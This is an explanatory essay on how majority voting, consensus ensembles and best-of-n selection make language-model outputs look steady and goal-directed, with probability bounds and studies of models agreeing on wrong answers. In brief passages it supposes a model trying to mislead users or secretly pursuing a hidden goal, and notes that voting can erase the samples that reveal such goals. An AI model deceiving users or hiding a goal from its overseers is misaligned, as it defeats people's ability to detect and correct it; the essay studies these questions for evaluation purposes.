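# How majority voting and best-of-n selection can make an AI system look as if it pursues a goal

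## Repeated sampling and the signs by which goals are recognised

A large language model can give different replies to the same question, so developers who need one dependable reply often run the model several times and use a second program to reduce the results to one. This final result varies far less than the single runs do. Someone who sees only the final results sees a system that repeatedly arrives at the same answer or takes the same action, and people commonly read such consistency as a sign of a goal. Here the consistency comes at least partly from how the second program selects, so it is unclear what, if anything, it shows about goals.

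### Why one prompt gives many answers

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model writes one token at a time, each token being a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A decoder turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour high scores more strongly. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token.

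One different token early on can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens. The consequences grow when the model works as an agent, calling tools, observing the results and acting again in a loop. Given the same customer message, a support agent may ask a clarifying question on one run, look up the account on a second and recommend passing the case to a human on a third.

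On shared servers, a model's answers often vary between runs even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes random sampling. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result, and a server that handles several requests together chooses that order according to the shape of the batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting differences are in the last bit of the numbers, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. A user may therefore get a different answer because of what other people sent at the same moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab for the view that this is a main reason why most commercial models look unpredictable to their users; specially written software can remove the effect. Earlier work cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical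 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found more variation between runs as outputs grew longer, which would explain why models that write out long reasoning before they answer vary more than others. An agent's runs can also differ because its environment changes between them, and fixing the random seed does not stop a web page from changing.

For the question of goals, how a model's answers are distributed matters more than why they vary. A *sample* is one complete answer or course of action that a model produces at random for a prompt. The model's *answer distribution* for that prompt is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible final answer, and the *modal answer* is the most probable one. Different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) treats a sample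 as a reasoning path paired with a final answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it.

A modal answer can have a low probability. An answer with a probability of 0.3 is modal if the other 0.7 is spread over many less likely answers. A modal answer can also be wrong. In *Self-consistency*, a post on a Taiwanese programming site, the developer tingerwu (2026) reports asking a small model eight times for the integer that satisfies two inequalities. The model answered 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 3, and the correct answer is 2. Eight samples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model answers 1 about half the time, and 2 and 3 about a quarter of the time each. The modal answer would then be wrong, and the single-sample rate of the right answer (how often one sample, before any selection, gives it) would be about a quarter.

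### From many samples to one output

A *scaffold* is the program around a model that calls it, combines or selects its samples, and acts on the result. The scaffold output is the single answer or action that the scaffold returns. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, describe the standard practice of drawing multiple independent samples in parallel, then taking the majority answer, or the best sample if there is a way to check them.

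Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs only the samples. The scaffold draws several, ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one, even when it has less than half the votes. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), for problems that a model works through in written steps. Their intuition was that faulty reasoning goes wrong in many different ways and so is less likely to reach the same answer twice. Voting often improves accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over forty samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. But more samples make the vote more reliable only at finding the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong,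 as with tingerwu's inequality, for which the vote returned 1.

A consensus ensemble puts the question to several different models and returns the answer most of them give, or the most common answer in their pooled samples. Its users hope that models with different training will make different mistakes. Where the models have learned the same mistake from similar data, the ensemble repeats it, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Pooling can also give the ensemble a steady preference that none of its members has, which matters when preferences are taken as signs of goals. Suppose three models each give a different favourite answer 50% of the time, and all three give the same fourth answer 40% of the time. The fourth answer is then by far the most common in the pooled samples, although no single model prefers it.

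In best-of-n selection, the scaffold draws n samples, a separate *verifier* scores each, and the scaffold returns the one with the highest score. The verifier may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, another trained model or a person. Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, used tests to select among programs written by small models. With eight parallel attempts, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) roughly matched one with 32 billion on one set of programming problems and beat it on three others, using about a quarter of the memory. The gain depends on the model writing a correct program within a modest number of tries, because the verifier can only choose among the samples it is given.

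In tingerwu's wider trial of 64 mathematics problems, the first sample was right on 5 and a vote over eight samples was right on 13. At least one of the eight samples was right on 23 problems, so a verifier that recognised correct answers would have scored 23. On the ten problems that make up the difference, the model had produced the right answer but the vote did not select it.

Majority voting and best-of-n selection both treat the samples as independent, but developers do not always do so. Park and colleagues let agents share their findings through a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team did as well as four times as many agents working separately. Agreement within such a team is a different kind of evidence from agreement among independent samples, since one agent may have copied another.

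Commercial systems use parallel sampling too, though their makers publish little about how the final answer is selected. In its safety document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation run in parallel while the model answers. OpenAI generally treats the plain model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro version's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risks. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced a Pro version of a later model. In its developer guide for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that pro mode "performs more model work than standard mode" and costs more, but doesn't explain how the extra work becomes one answer. Google likewise credits Gemini 3 Deep Think's scores to "advanced parallel reasoning" over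 several hypotheses at once. An outsider who studies the behaviour of such a product therefore may not know whether a vote, a verifier or something else determines the final output.

### How observers recognise a goal

Biologists came to treat *equifinality*, reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes, as one sign that a process is directed towards an end. The term goes back to the German embryologist Hans Driesch. In the 1890s he separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a whole, though smaller, larva. He concluded that a non-mechanical force guided development. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general systems theory, adopted the idea of equifinality but argued that we should expect it in any open system, meaning one that exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. For example,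 a basin with the tap running and the drain open settles at the same water level whether it started full or empty, even though it has no goal.

A related sign is *persistence*, which a system shows if it returns to its course towards an end state after something pushes it off, as when a dog runs around a fence to reach its owner. Observers also test for *invariance* by changing features that should be irrelevant to the supposed goal, such as the colour of the fence, and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Philosophers have based accounts of goal-directedness on signs like these. Biologists have long worried about them too, and Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that colleagues could call a process end-directed without implying that anything had planned it.

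A much simpler tendency can produce much of the same evidence. If food is at the end of the left arm of a T-shaped maze, a rat that always turns left and a rat that turns towards food will behave identically on every trial. This remains true if the experimenter repaints the walls, dims the lights or starts the rats further back. Their behaviour differs only when the experimenter moves the food to the right arm. The rat that still turns left has a *stable bias*, a reliable tendency towards one action that does not depend on what the action brings about. The rat that follows the food shows *goal-directedness*, which means it chooses an action for its outcome, so its choice changes when the effects of its actions change.

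Selection can make a weak tendency look like a firm one. Suppose a rat turns left on six runs out of ten, wherever the food is. Each day, an experimenter runs it 101 times and writes down only the direction it took more often. She will write "left" nearly every day, though the rat's tendency is no stronger than before. Now suppose a colleague's rat turns at random, and he keeps only the runs that end at the food. His records will show a rat that always finds the food, even when he moves it, because he selects runs by their outcome while the rat still turns at random.

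A plain majority vote works like the notebook that reads "left". It only counts answers and has no target of its own, so if the model favoured a different answer, the vote would return that one just as steadily. A verifier, however, may contain a target. A test suite that passes only programs which sort a list correctly sets a standard for results, and that standard stays the same whichever model supplies the programs. A verifier that only checks whether an answer is a whole number also sets a standard, but hardly anybody would call it a goal.

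*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* seems to blur this line by classing majority voting as equivalent to best-of-n, with the vote count as an implicit score. That is formally fair, since the scaffold returns the answer with the highest count. But the score consists entirely of the model's own answers, so replacing the model with one that has a different most common answer would change the supposed target. The sorting tests would still require a sorted list whichever model was used.

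The model may have a target even if the vote has none. If each sample already selects its action to bring about an outcome, the vote will usually return an action selected in that way. As long as the food stays in the left arm, this looks the same from outside as a vote over samples that merely tend to go left.

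## How a majority vote turns a leaning into a near-certainty

The experimenter who ran her rat 101 times a day recorded only the more frequent turn, so she wrote "left" nearly every day, although the rat turned left on only six runs in ten. Majority voting has the same effect on a model's answers. The scaffold draws n samples, extracts a final answer from each, and counts the votes.

The extraction can be crude. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is" for arithmetic problems and ignored the rest of the text. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the whole text, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, almost the same as a plain count, because the model gave its solutions nearly equal probabilities whether they were right or wrong.

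### Two possible answers

Suppose that the model can answer only A or B, that each sample is A with probability p regardless of the others, and that n is odd. A wins if it gets at least (n + 1)/2 of the votes, so its chance of winning is a sum of binomial terms:

P(A wins) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. With p = 0.6 and three samples, A wins three votes to none with probability 0.216 and two to one with probability 0.432, for a total of 0.648. The table gives A's chance of winning for four values of p.

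| Single-sample rate | 1 sample | 3 samples | 11 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

Drawing more samples makes A more likely to win because its share of the votes varies less. That share averages 60% however many samples the scaffold draws, but its standard deviation falls from about 15 percentage points with 11 samples to about 5 with 101. With 101 samples, A loses only if its share falls about two standard deviations below that average.

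A 51% answer is ten times closer to one half than a 60% answer, so it needs about a hundred times as many samples, roughly 10,000, to win 98% of votes. If retraining moved the model from 51% A to 49% A, its single samples would look almost the same as before, but the output of a scaffold that votes over 10,000 samples would change from nearly always A to nearly always B.

Condorcet published the same calculation in 1785 for juries, with A as the correct verdict. A larger jury is more reliable if each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

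### Several possible answers

With more than two possible answers, an answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than each rival. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives the exact probability as a sum over every possible combination of vote counts, which soon has too many terms to compute. It also gives a one-line upper bound.

Let p be the probability of the modal answer and q that of one rival. Keep a running score S that goes up by 1 when a sample gives the rival, down by 1 when it gives the modal answer, and stays put otherwise. The rival ties or beats the modal answer exactly when S ends at zero or above. Now take any number t of at least 1. The quantity t^S is always positive, and it is at least 1 whenever S is zero or more, so the chance of that happening cannot exceed the average value of t^S. Because the samples are independent,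 this average is a product of n equal factors:

(1 − p − q + qt + p/t)^n

It is smallest when t = √(p/q), which gives

P(rival ties or beats the modal answer) ≤ (1 − (√p − √q)²)^n

The sum of the bounds for all rivals is an upper limit on the chance that the modal answer fails to win outright. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also prove that, for the closest rival, the bound's rate of decline is the true rate as n grows.

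Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, and a vote is taken over 500 samples. The chance that the 25% answer ties or beats the 35% answer is at most about 0.9916^500, or 0.015, and the matching bound for each of the 20% answers is about 0.00003. The 35% answer therefore wins at least 98% of such votes, even though nearly two thirds of the samples give a different answer. A normal approximation puts the actual figure near 99.8%. With forty samples, the number Wang and colleagues used, the three bounds add up to more than 1, so they no longer show that the 35% answer is likely to win, and the 25% answer would tie or lead it in nearly a quarter of votes.

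*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a simpler bound that uses only the size of the lead and the number of possible answers. For the same four shares, it guarantees a win in just 75% of 500-sample votes. It is weaker because it ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Li and Long (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that a lead of a given size makes a win more likely when the rivals' shares are small. Suppose the modal answer has 15% and seventeen rivals have 5% each. The lead is still ten points, but 250 samples are now enough to guarantee a win in 98% of votes, so the scaffold would almost always return an answer that the model gives only 15% of the time.

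### What disappears from the output

The lower rows of the table show the same process for behaviours that appear in a minority of samples. If a model behaves in some way in 10% of its samples, a majority vote over eleven samples returns that behaviour about three times in ten thousand, even though at least one of the eleven shows it 69% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states that when a correct answer is possible but not the most common, the chance that some sample contains it approaches 1 as n grows, while the chance that the vote returns it approaches 0.

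An observer who sees only the scaffold's outputs would conclude that the system almost never does what the model does one time in ten. Those exceptions may be the runs in which the model acts against its supposed goal, in which case the vote removes evidence against the goal along with the noise.

If the modal answer is wrong, the correct answer is one of the rivals, and Li and Long prove that the correct answer's chance of winning shrinks exponentially under the same formula. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses the word "backfire" for cases where voting lowers accuracy like this. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), the proof that the vote settles on the modal answer doesn't depend on which answer is right or why the model favours one. Voting therefore makes a 60% leaning just as steady whether it comes from a phrase common in the training data or from working out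 what each action would bring about.

### Voting compared with averaging

Averaging a model's outputs has a milder effect than voting on them, although people often describe voting as a way of averaging out randomness. Suppose a model reports a probability instead of choosing an answer, and it assigns the wrong diagnosis a probability that varies between runs, with a mean of 0.6. Averaging over many runs removes the fluctuation but leaves the mean at 0.6. Now suppose that each run names a diagnosis and is wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote raises the error rate on this question to 75% with 11 samples, 98% with 101 and almost exactly 100% with 1,001.

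Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, observe that a vote between two options is a rounded average. If the answers are coded 0 and 1, their mean is the share of votes for 1, and the vote produces certainty by rounding that share to 0 or 1. A scaffold that averaged probabilities and then reported only the top answer would have the same problem.

Mattei and Garreau averaged the predictions of more and more randomly thinned copies of a neural network that classified images of skin lesions as melanoma or benign. As they added copies, accuracy rose for images on which the average was approaching the right diagnosis and fell for those on which it was approaching the wrong one. The cross-entropy, a penalty calculated from the predicted probability of the true diagnosis, fell in both groups. They prove that adding members to an average never increases the expected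 penalty if the penalty is convex, meaning that an averaged prediction is never penalised more than its members are on average. Cross-entropy is convex, but a count of right and wrong answers is not.

Averaging predictions leaves their bias (the gap between the central prediction and the truth) unchanged when errors are measured by their squares. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) show in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that a plain average of probabilities can raise or lower the bias under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, because the central prediction is then an average of logarithms. In their experiments, averaging lowered the bias. But a plain average always lies between the lowest and highest predictions that went into it, so it cannot turn a collection of 60% predictions into a prediction of 100%.

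### Independence and a clear lead

The formulas assume that samples are independent given the prompt. Samples from one model can meet this assumption even though they share its training and therefore its mistakes, because p and q already include those mistakes. The assumption fails when one sample carries further information about another, for instance because agents read each other's work or the provider changes the model halfway through. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives an approximate correction. If any two samples have correlation ρ, then n of them are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 samples are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a 60% answer would win roughly 73% of votes instead of 98%. Drawing more would hardly help, since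 no number of samples would be equivalent to more than ten.

The modal answer also needs a clear lead. If the two most likely answers are equally likely, the vote never settles on either. Ties in the count are common when n is small and even. With p = 0.6 and two samples, A gets both votes 36% of the time and ties 48% of the time. If a coin toss breaks the ties, A wins 60% of the time, the same as with a single sample. Li and Long broke ties by alphabetical order in their experiments. A rule like that gives the scaffold a small stable bias based only on spelling.

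The size of the lead also shows how fragile the result is. Replacing one sample can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. As *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) notes, no single replacement can overturn a lead of three or more. Some scaffolds keep sampling until one answer leads by a set number of votes.

### Which answers count as the same

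A scaffold has to group equivalent answers before it can count votes. Suppose a model answers "one third" in 35% of samples, "one half" in 25% and "0.5" in 20%. If the scaffold compares the texts literally, "one third" wins. If it groups "one half" and "0.5" together, one half wins with 45%.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) calculate in *Which Answers Agree?* how much a vote can depend on whether the wrong answers agree. In their example, eight of a model's twenty responses are correct, and the scaffold takes a vote over nine drawn at random from the twenty. If the other twelve all give the same wrong answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different wrong answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. The model is correct equally often in both cases, so no one can predict the vote's result from the model's single-sample accuracy alone.

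Whether two answers are equivalent is usually a matter of fact for numbers, but it can be a matter of judgement for actions. A support agent might look up the customer's account in 40% of samples, ask for the order number in 30% and ask for the delivery address in 30%. If the programmer counts these as three actions, the system consistently looks up accounts. If the programmer counts both questions as "ask for details", it consistently asks for details. Mouzouni calls grouping different answers together over-merging, and separating equivalent ones under-merging. Computer programs are also hard to group because two programs that do the same job rarely have the same text, so a scaffold has to group them by how they behave when run.

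A grouping rule can also bring in a standard from outside the model. Gui and colleagues require their rule to ignore which answers are correct, but for open-ended questions, Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 label each response correct or incorrect before grouping. This labelling applies GPT-4.1's own standard, though the count that follows adds none.

When nearly every answer is different, a plain vote ends in a many-way tie. One remedy is to weight each sample's vote by a score. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, show that this weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote if all the scores are equal and best-of-n selection if almost no two answers match. The same scaffold's output may therefore reflect the model's leaning on one prompt and the scorer's preference on the next.

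### Why temperature zero can give a different answer

Setting the temperature to zero also makes a model's output steady, apart from the rounding effects on shared servers, and it needs only one run. But it may give a different answer from a vote, because the decoder picks the most likely next token at each step, while a vote estimates the most likely final answer by counting all the sampled texts that lead to it.

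Decoding at temperature zero and taking a majority vote can give different answers. Suppose a model opens its solution one way 60% of the time and then answers 7 with probability 0.55 and 8 with probability 0.45. The other 40% of the time, it opens differently and always answers 8. At temperature zero, the model always takes the more common opening and answers 7. But the overall probability of 7 is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%, and that of 8 is 67%, so a vote over 101 samples would return 8 more than 99.9% of the time.

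Longer texts leave more room for such differences because any one path through them is improbable. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most likely word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. After seven steps, the most likely path has a probability of 0.45^7, or about 0.0037, so random sampling would produce it about once in 270 draws. The other paths may rarely end in the same answer.

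Wang and colleagues measured the gain from voting for PaLM-540B on GSM8K by comparing a majority vote with a temperature-zero run. The scores were about 18 points apart, so the two methods must have given different answers on at least that share of the problems. Both methods give steady output, so if steadiness were evidence of a goal, the same model could appear to have one goal under a vote and another at temperature zero.

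## How often repeated samples of real models agree on a wrong answer

How much steadiness a vote adds depends on how a real model's samples are spread. If 95% of them give the same answer, the scaffold's output is hardly steadier than a single sample, but if only 35% do, nearly all of the steadiness comes from the vote. Wrong answers are the most informative when asking whether the model pursues a goal. The model's ability to solve the problem is enough to explain agreement on a right answer, but an observer may take a steady wrong answer to mean that the model is aiming at something else.

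### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely single samples scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

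Statisticians usually estimate the two terms by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and drew at least 30 samples per question, changing the random seed and, on multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The longer these models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Even on the same question, samples with more reasoning than the median had less consistent errors than shorter ones, at similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

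One experiment in the paper used 320 samples from o4-mini for every question in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. Each sample gave a probability for every option. These probabilities were averaged in groups of up to 32 samples, and ten groups with no samples in common were compared. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell as the groups grew.

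The experiment averaged probabilities instead of taking a vote, and the two methods can have opposite effects on the error. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model answers B in 60% of samples and A in the rest. An output's error is the weight it puts on B, so a perfect output scores 0.

| Output | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 40% |
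| Average of 32 samples | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2% |
| Majority vote over 101 samples | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% |

Averaging and voting both reduce error-incoherence to 2%. Averaging removes variance, which lowers the error, while voting turns variance into bias, which here raises the error to nearly its maximum.

### Whether bias shows a wrong goal

The paper treats failures that consist mostly of bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. In their blog post about it, Hägele and colleagues call zero incoherence "analogous to classic misalignment risk". This inference is doubtful because counting answers can lower error-incoherence without giving the system a goal. In the table, error-incoherence falls from 40% to 2% when a scaffold takes a vote over the model's samples, although the model itself is unchanged.

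The formula uses only the outputs and the correct answer, so its result doesn't depend on why a model gave those outputs. Three models that always pick option C would have the same bias and no variance, even if one favours the letter, another has learned something false, and the third is trying to mislead the user.

Critics made a similar point with more extreme cases. They said that a broken model that gives the same output whatever the input counts as perfectly coherent, and so does a rock. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepted this for the broken model but replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's behavior with it. The reply is correct, but it also means that whoever does the measuring chooses the target in the formula. A large bias shows that the system reliably misses that target, but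 doesn't show whether it has a different one.

Critics also objected that bias from inability differs from bias from propensity. The objection concerned an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpreted this as larger models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. The critics answered that the smallest models were biased because they could not do the task, and that there was no evidence they had a different objective. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a particular way, and that inability can cause one. He is right on that definition, but it reduces a propensity to a stable bias, which a system can have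 without any goal.

A third complaint was that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it is almost never wrong. Sohl-Dickstein thought such a model would still be safer, because any goal it pursued against its training would change from one run to the next.

He also denied that the measure leaves out models that secretly pursue a goal of their own. Such a model, he argued, would consistently produce an outcome that nobody intended, which is bias. This supports inferring bias from a hidden goal, but the claim at issue is the reverse, that bias indicates a goal. Even the inference from a goal to bias has exceptions. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a player with a definite goal shows high variance. Still, a capable system with one fixed wrong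 goal would often fail in the same way each time, so inconsistent errors among single samples are some evidence against such a goal. Scaffold output cannot provide this evidence, because the vote has already removed the inconsistency.

After the criticism, the authors revised the blog post to say that their measure describes only how errors divide into bias and variance. The post also says that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

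### How strongly samples agree when they are wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

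On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of the samples on average. In 77% of the sets of 50 samples, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and in 48% of those sets they agreed on a wrong answer. The most common answer from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini made up only 82% of the samples but was right slightly more often, 52% against 48%. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement for every participant who tried it. Ding cautions that a minority of GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong official answer, which would inflate these figures.

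Among GPT-4.1 mini's sets with at least 80% agreement, 28% had a wrong answer when the model was asked to reason in written steps, compared with 39% when it answered directly.

Ding then drew ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions from three Claude models, Haiku 4.5 (2025), Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Opus 4.7 (2026). Opus reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. When Sonnet and Haiku reached the same level of agreement, 20% of Sonnet's answers and 43% of Haiku's were wrong. These are rough estimates because there were so few questions and samples. Developers have since released stronger models, whose rates may differ.

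A vote can add little consistency to samples that agree this strongly. The consistency is already in the model's answer distribution, and most of it would be visible in single samples. On AIME, by contrast, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up only 46% of the samples on average and was right 17% of the time, so a scaffold that reported only the winning answer would hide most of the disagreement.

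Alignment tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences, may partly explain the strong agreement. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) models. Tuned versions had two to five times fewer than untuned ones, and at the very start of a reply the number could fall from about 12 to 1.2. These counts measure variety in wording rather than in final answers, and differently worded replies can still reach the same answer. But a model with fewer ways to begin a reply has fewer chances to reach a different answer. The paper also found that giving an untuned model the first few words of a tuned model's reply quickly narrowed its output, which suggests that the limited range of continuations was already present before tuning.

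Repeated samples can agree closely on a wrong answer in mathematics too. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Depending on the model, the most frequent answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems, and on those problems that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. On AIME the share was only 20% to 63%, perhaps because there are more ways to go wrong on harder problems.

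The main experiment in *Consensus is Not Verification* used yes-or-no questions whose answers no program can check. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. Five open-weight models from 2025, whose parameters anyone can download, gave 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures. No way of combining the samples, within one model or across all five, was consistently more accurate than a single sample. With at most 100 questions per test, the study could easily have missed gains of a few percentage points. For one model, gpt-oss-20B, voting seemed to raise accuracy on the reading questions from 74% to 80%.

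On the expert questions, which came from Humanity's Last Exam, the five models did far worse than guessing. Single samples from gpt-oss-120B were right 12% of the time, and its majority vote was right 9% of the time. These scores are low partly because the exam's makers removed questions that leading models of the time could answer. The subset also had only 35 questions. Even so, the results show that majority voting does not correct a model that strongly favors wrong answers.

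Combining samples can help in mathematics even without a verifier. Wang and colleagues gained about 18 points on school mathematics with a plain vote, presumably because the right answer was already the most common one on many of those problems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' conclusion that combining samples works in mathematics because a verifier can reject wrong answers is therefore incomplete.

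### How much a fixed preference explains

Samples might agree strongly on a wrong answer simply because the model has a fixed probability of giving each answer to a question, and each sample is drawn independently from those probabilities. Or the samples might agree more than independent draws would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using Ding's data, in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

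The agreement index covers only sets of samples in which the winning answer is wrong. It is the winner's average share of the votes divided by (1 − p)/(C − 1), where p is the single-sample accuracy and C is the number of possible answers. The divisor is the share each wrong answer would get if the errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, p is 0.474 and C is 4, so the divisor is 0.175. The index was 4.94, so when the winner was wrong, it received about 87% of the votes on average.

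Zhang and colleagues then simulated a model that has only a fixed preference among the answers to each question. To imitate one set of samples, they took the accuracy and the mix of wrong answers from the other sets for the same question and drew votes independently in those proportions. They left out the set being imitated so that its own agreement would not affect the prediction. From the simulated sets in which a wrong answer won, they computed the same index. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the winning wrong answer in the simulation took about 79% of the votes, or 0.91 of the observed agreement.

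| Models | Test | Share of observed agreement reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family (2025) | GPQA | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 family (2025) | AIME | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five Qwen and Gemma models (2026) | GPQA | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Five Qwen and Gemma models (2026) | AIME | 1.01 to 1.06 |

A simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly across the wrong options reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 family. Wrong samples therefore cluster on particular wrong answers to each question more than the small number of options can explain.

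For the five newer models, which have open weights, fixed preferences and independent draws account for all of the agreement. Some values are slightly above 1 because each preference was estimated from only three other sets of samples. When Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data from known preferences and estimated those preferences in the same way, the values exceeded 1 by the same amount.

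The data cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling procedure, so they do not establish that GPT-4.1's samples influence one another in a way that those of the open-weight models do not. The GPT-4.1 samples came from many people with their own prompts, while Zhang and colleagues collected the open-weight samples themselves, using a single prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and four sets of 32 votes per question.

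Differences between prompts could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of the participants' prompts lead a model to answer 7 in 90% of samples and 8 in the rest, the other half lead to the reverse, and both answers are wrong. Within each set, 90% of the samples agree. But a simulation that pools many other participants' sets draws 7 and 8 equally often, and its most common answer gets only about 56% of 50 votes, so it reproduces 62% of the agreement even though every sample was drawn independently. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between sets by as much as the data suggested, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than they had observed. Their sample counts are also consistent with this explanation. On both tests, the simulation did worst for GPT-4.1 mini answering directly, which had nearly seven sets per question to pool, compared with about two and a half for the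 others.

Prompt differences would also explain why GPT-4.1 mini's winning answer differed between paired sets of 50 samples on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME problems. A vote's output may be steady when the same prompt is repeated but change when someone rewords the prompt.

Samples can share a mistake and still be independent once the question and the prompt are fixed, although several of the studies say that voting fails because a model's errors are correlated. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for a different kind of dependence, in which a model gets certain groups of questions right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no detectable pattern of this kind. The pattern appeared only when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples.

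A share near 1 means that the agreement among samples adds no evidence about goals beyond what the answer distribution already contains. The share doesn't show where the preference comes from. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it comes from the training data, and a preference that served some further goal would produce the same figures.

### Preferences for letters and positions

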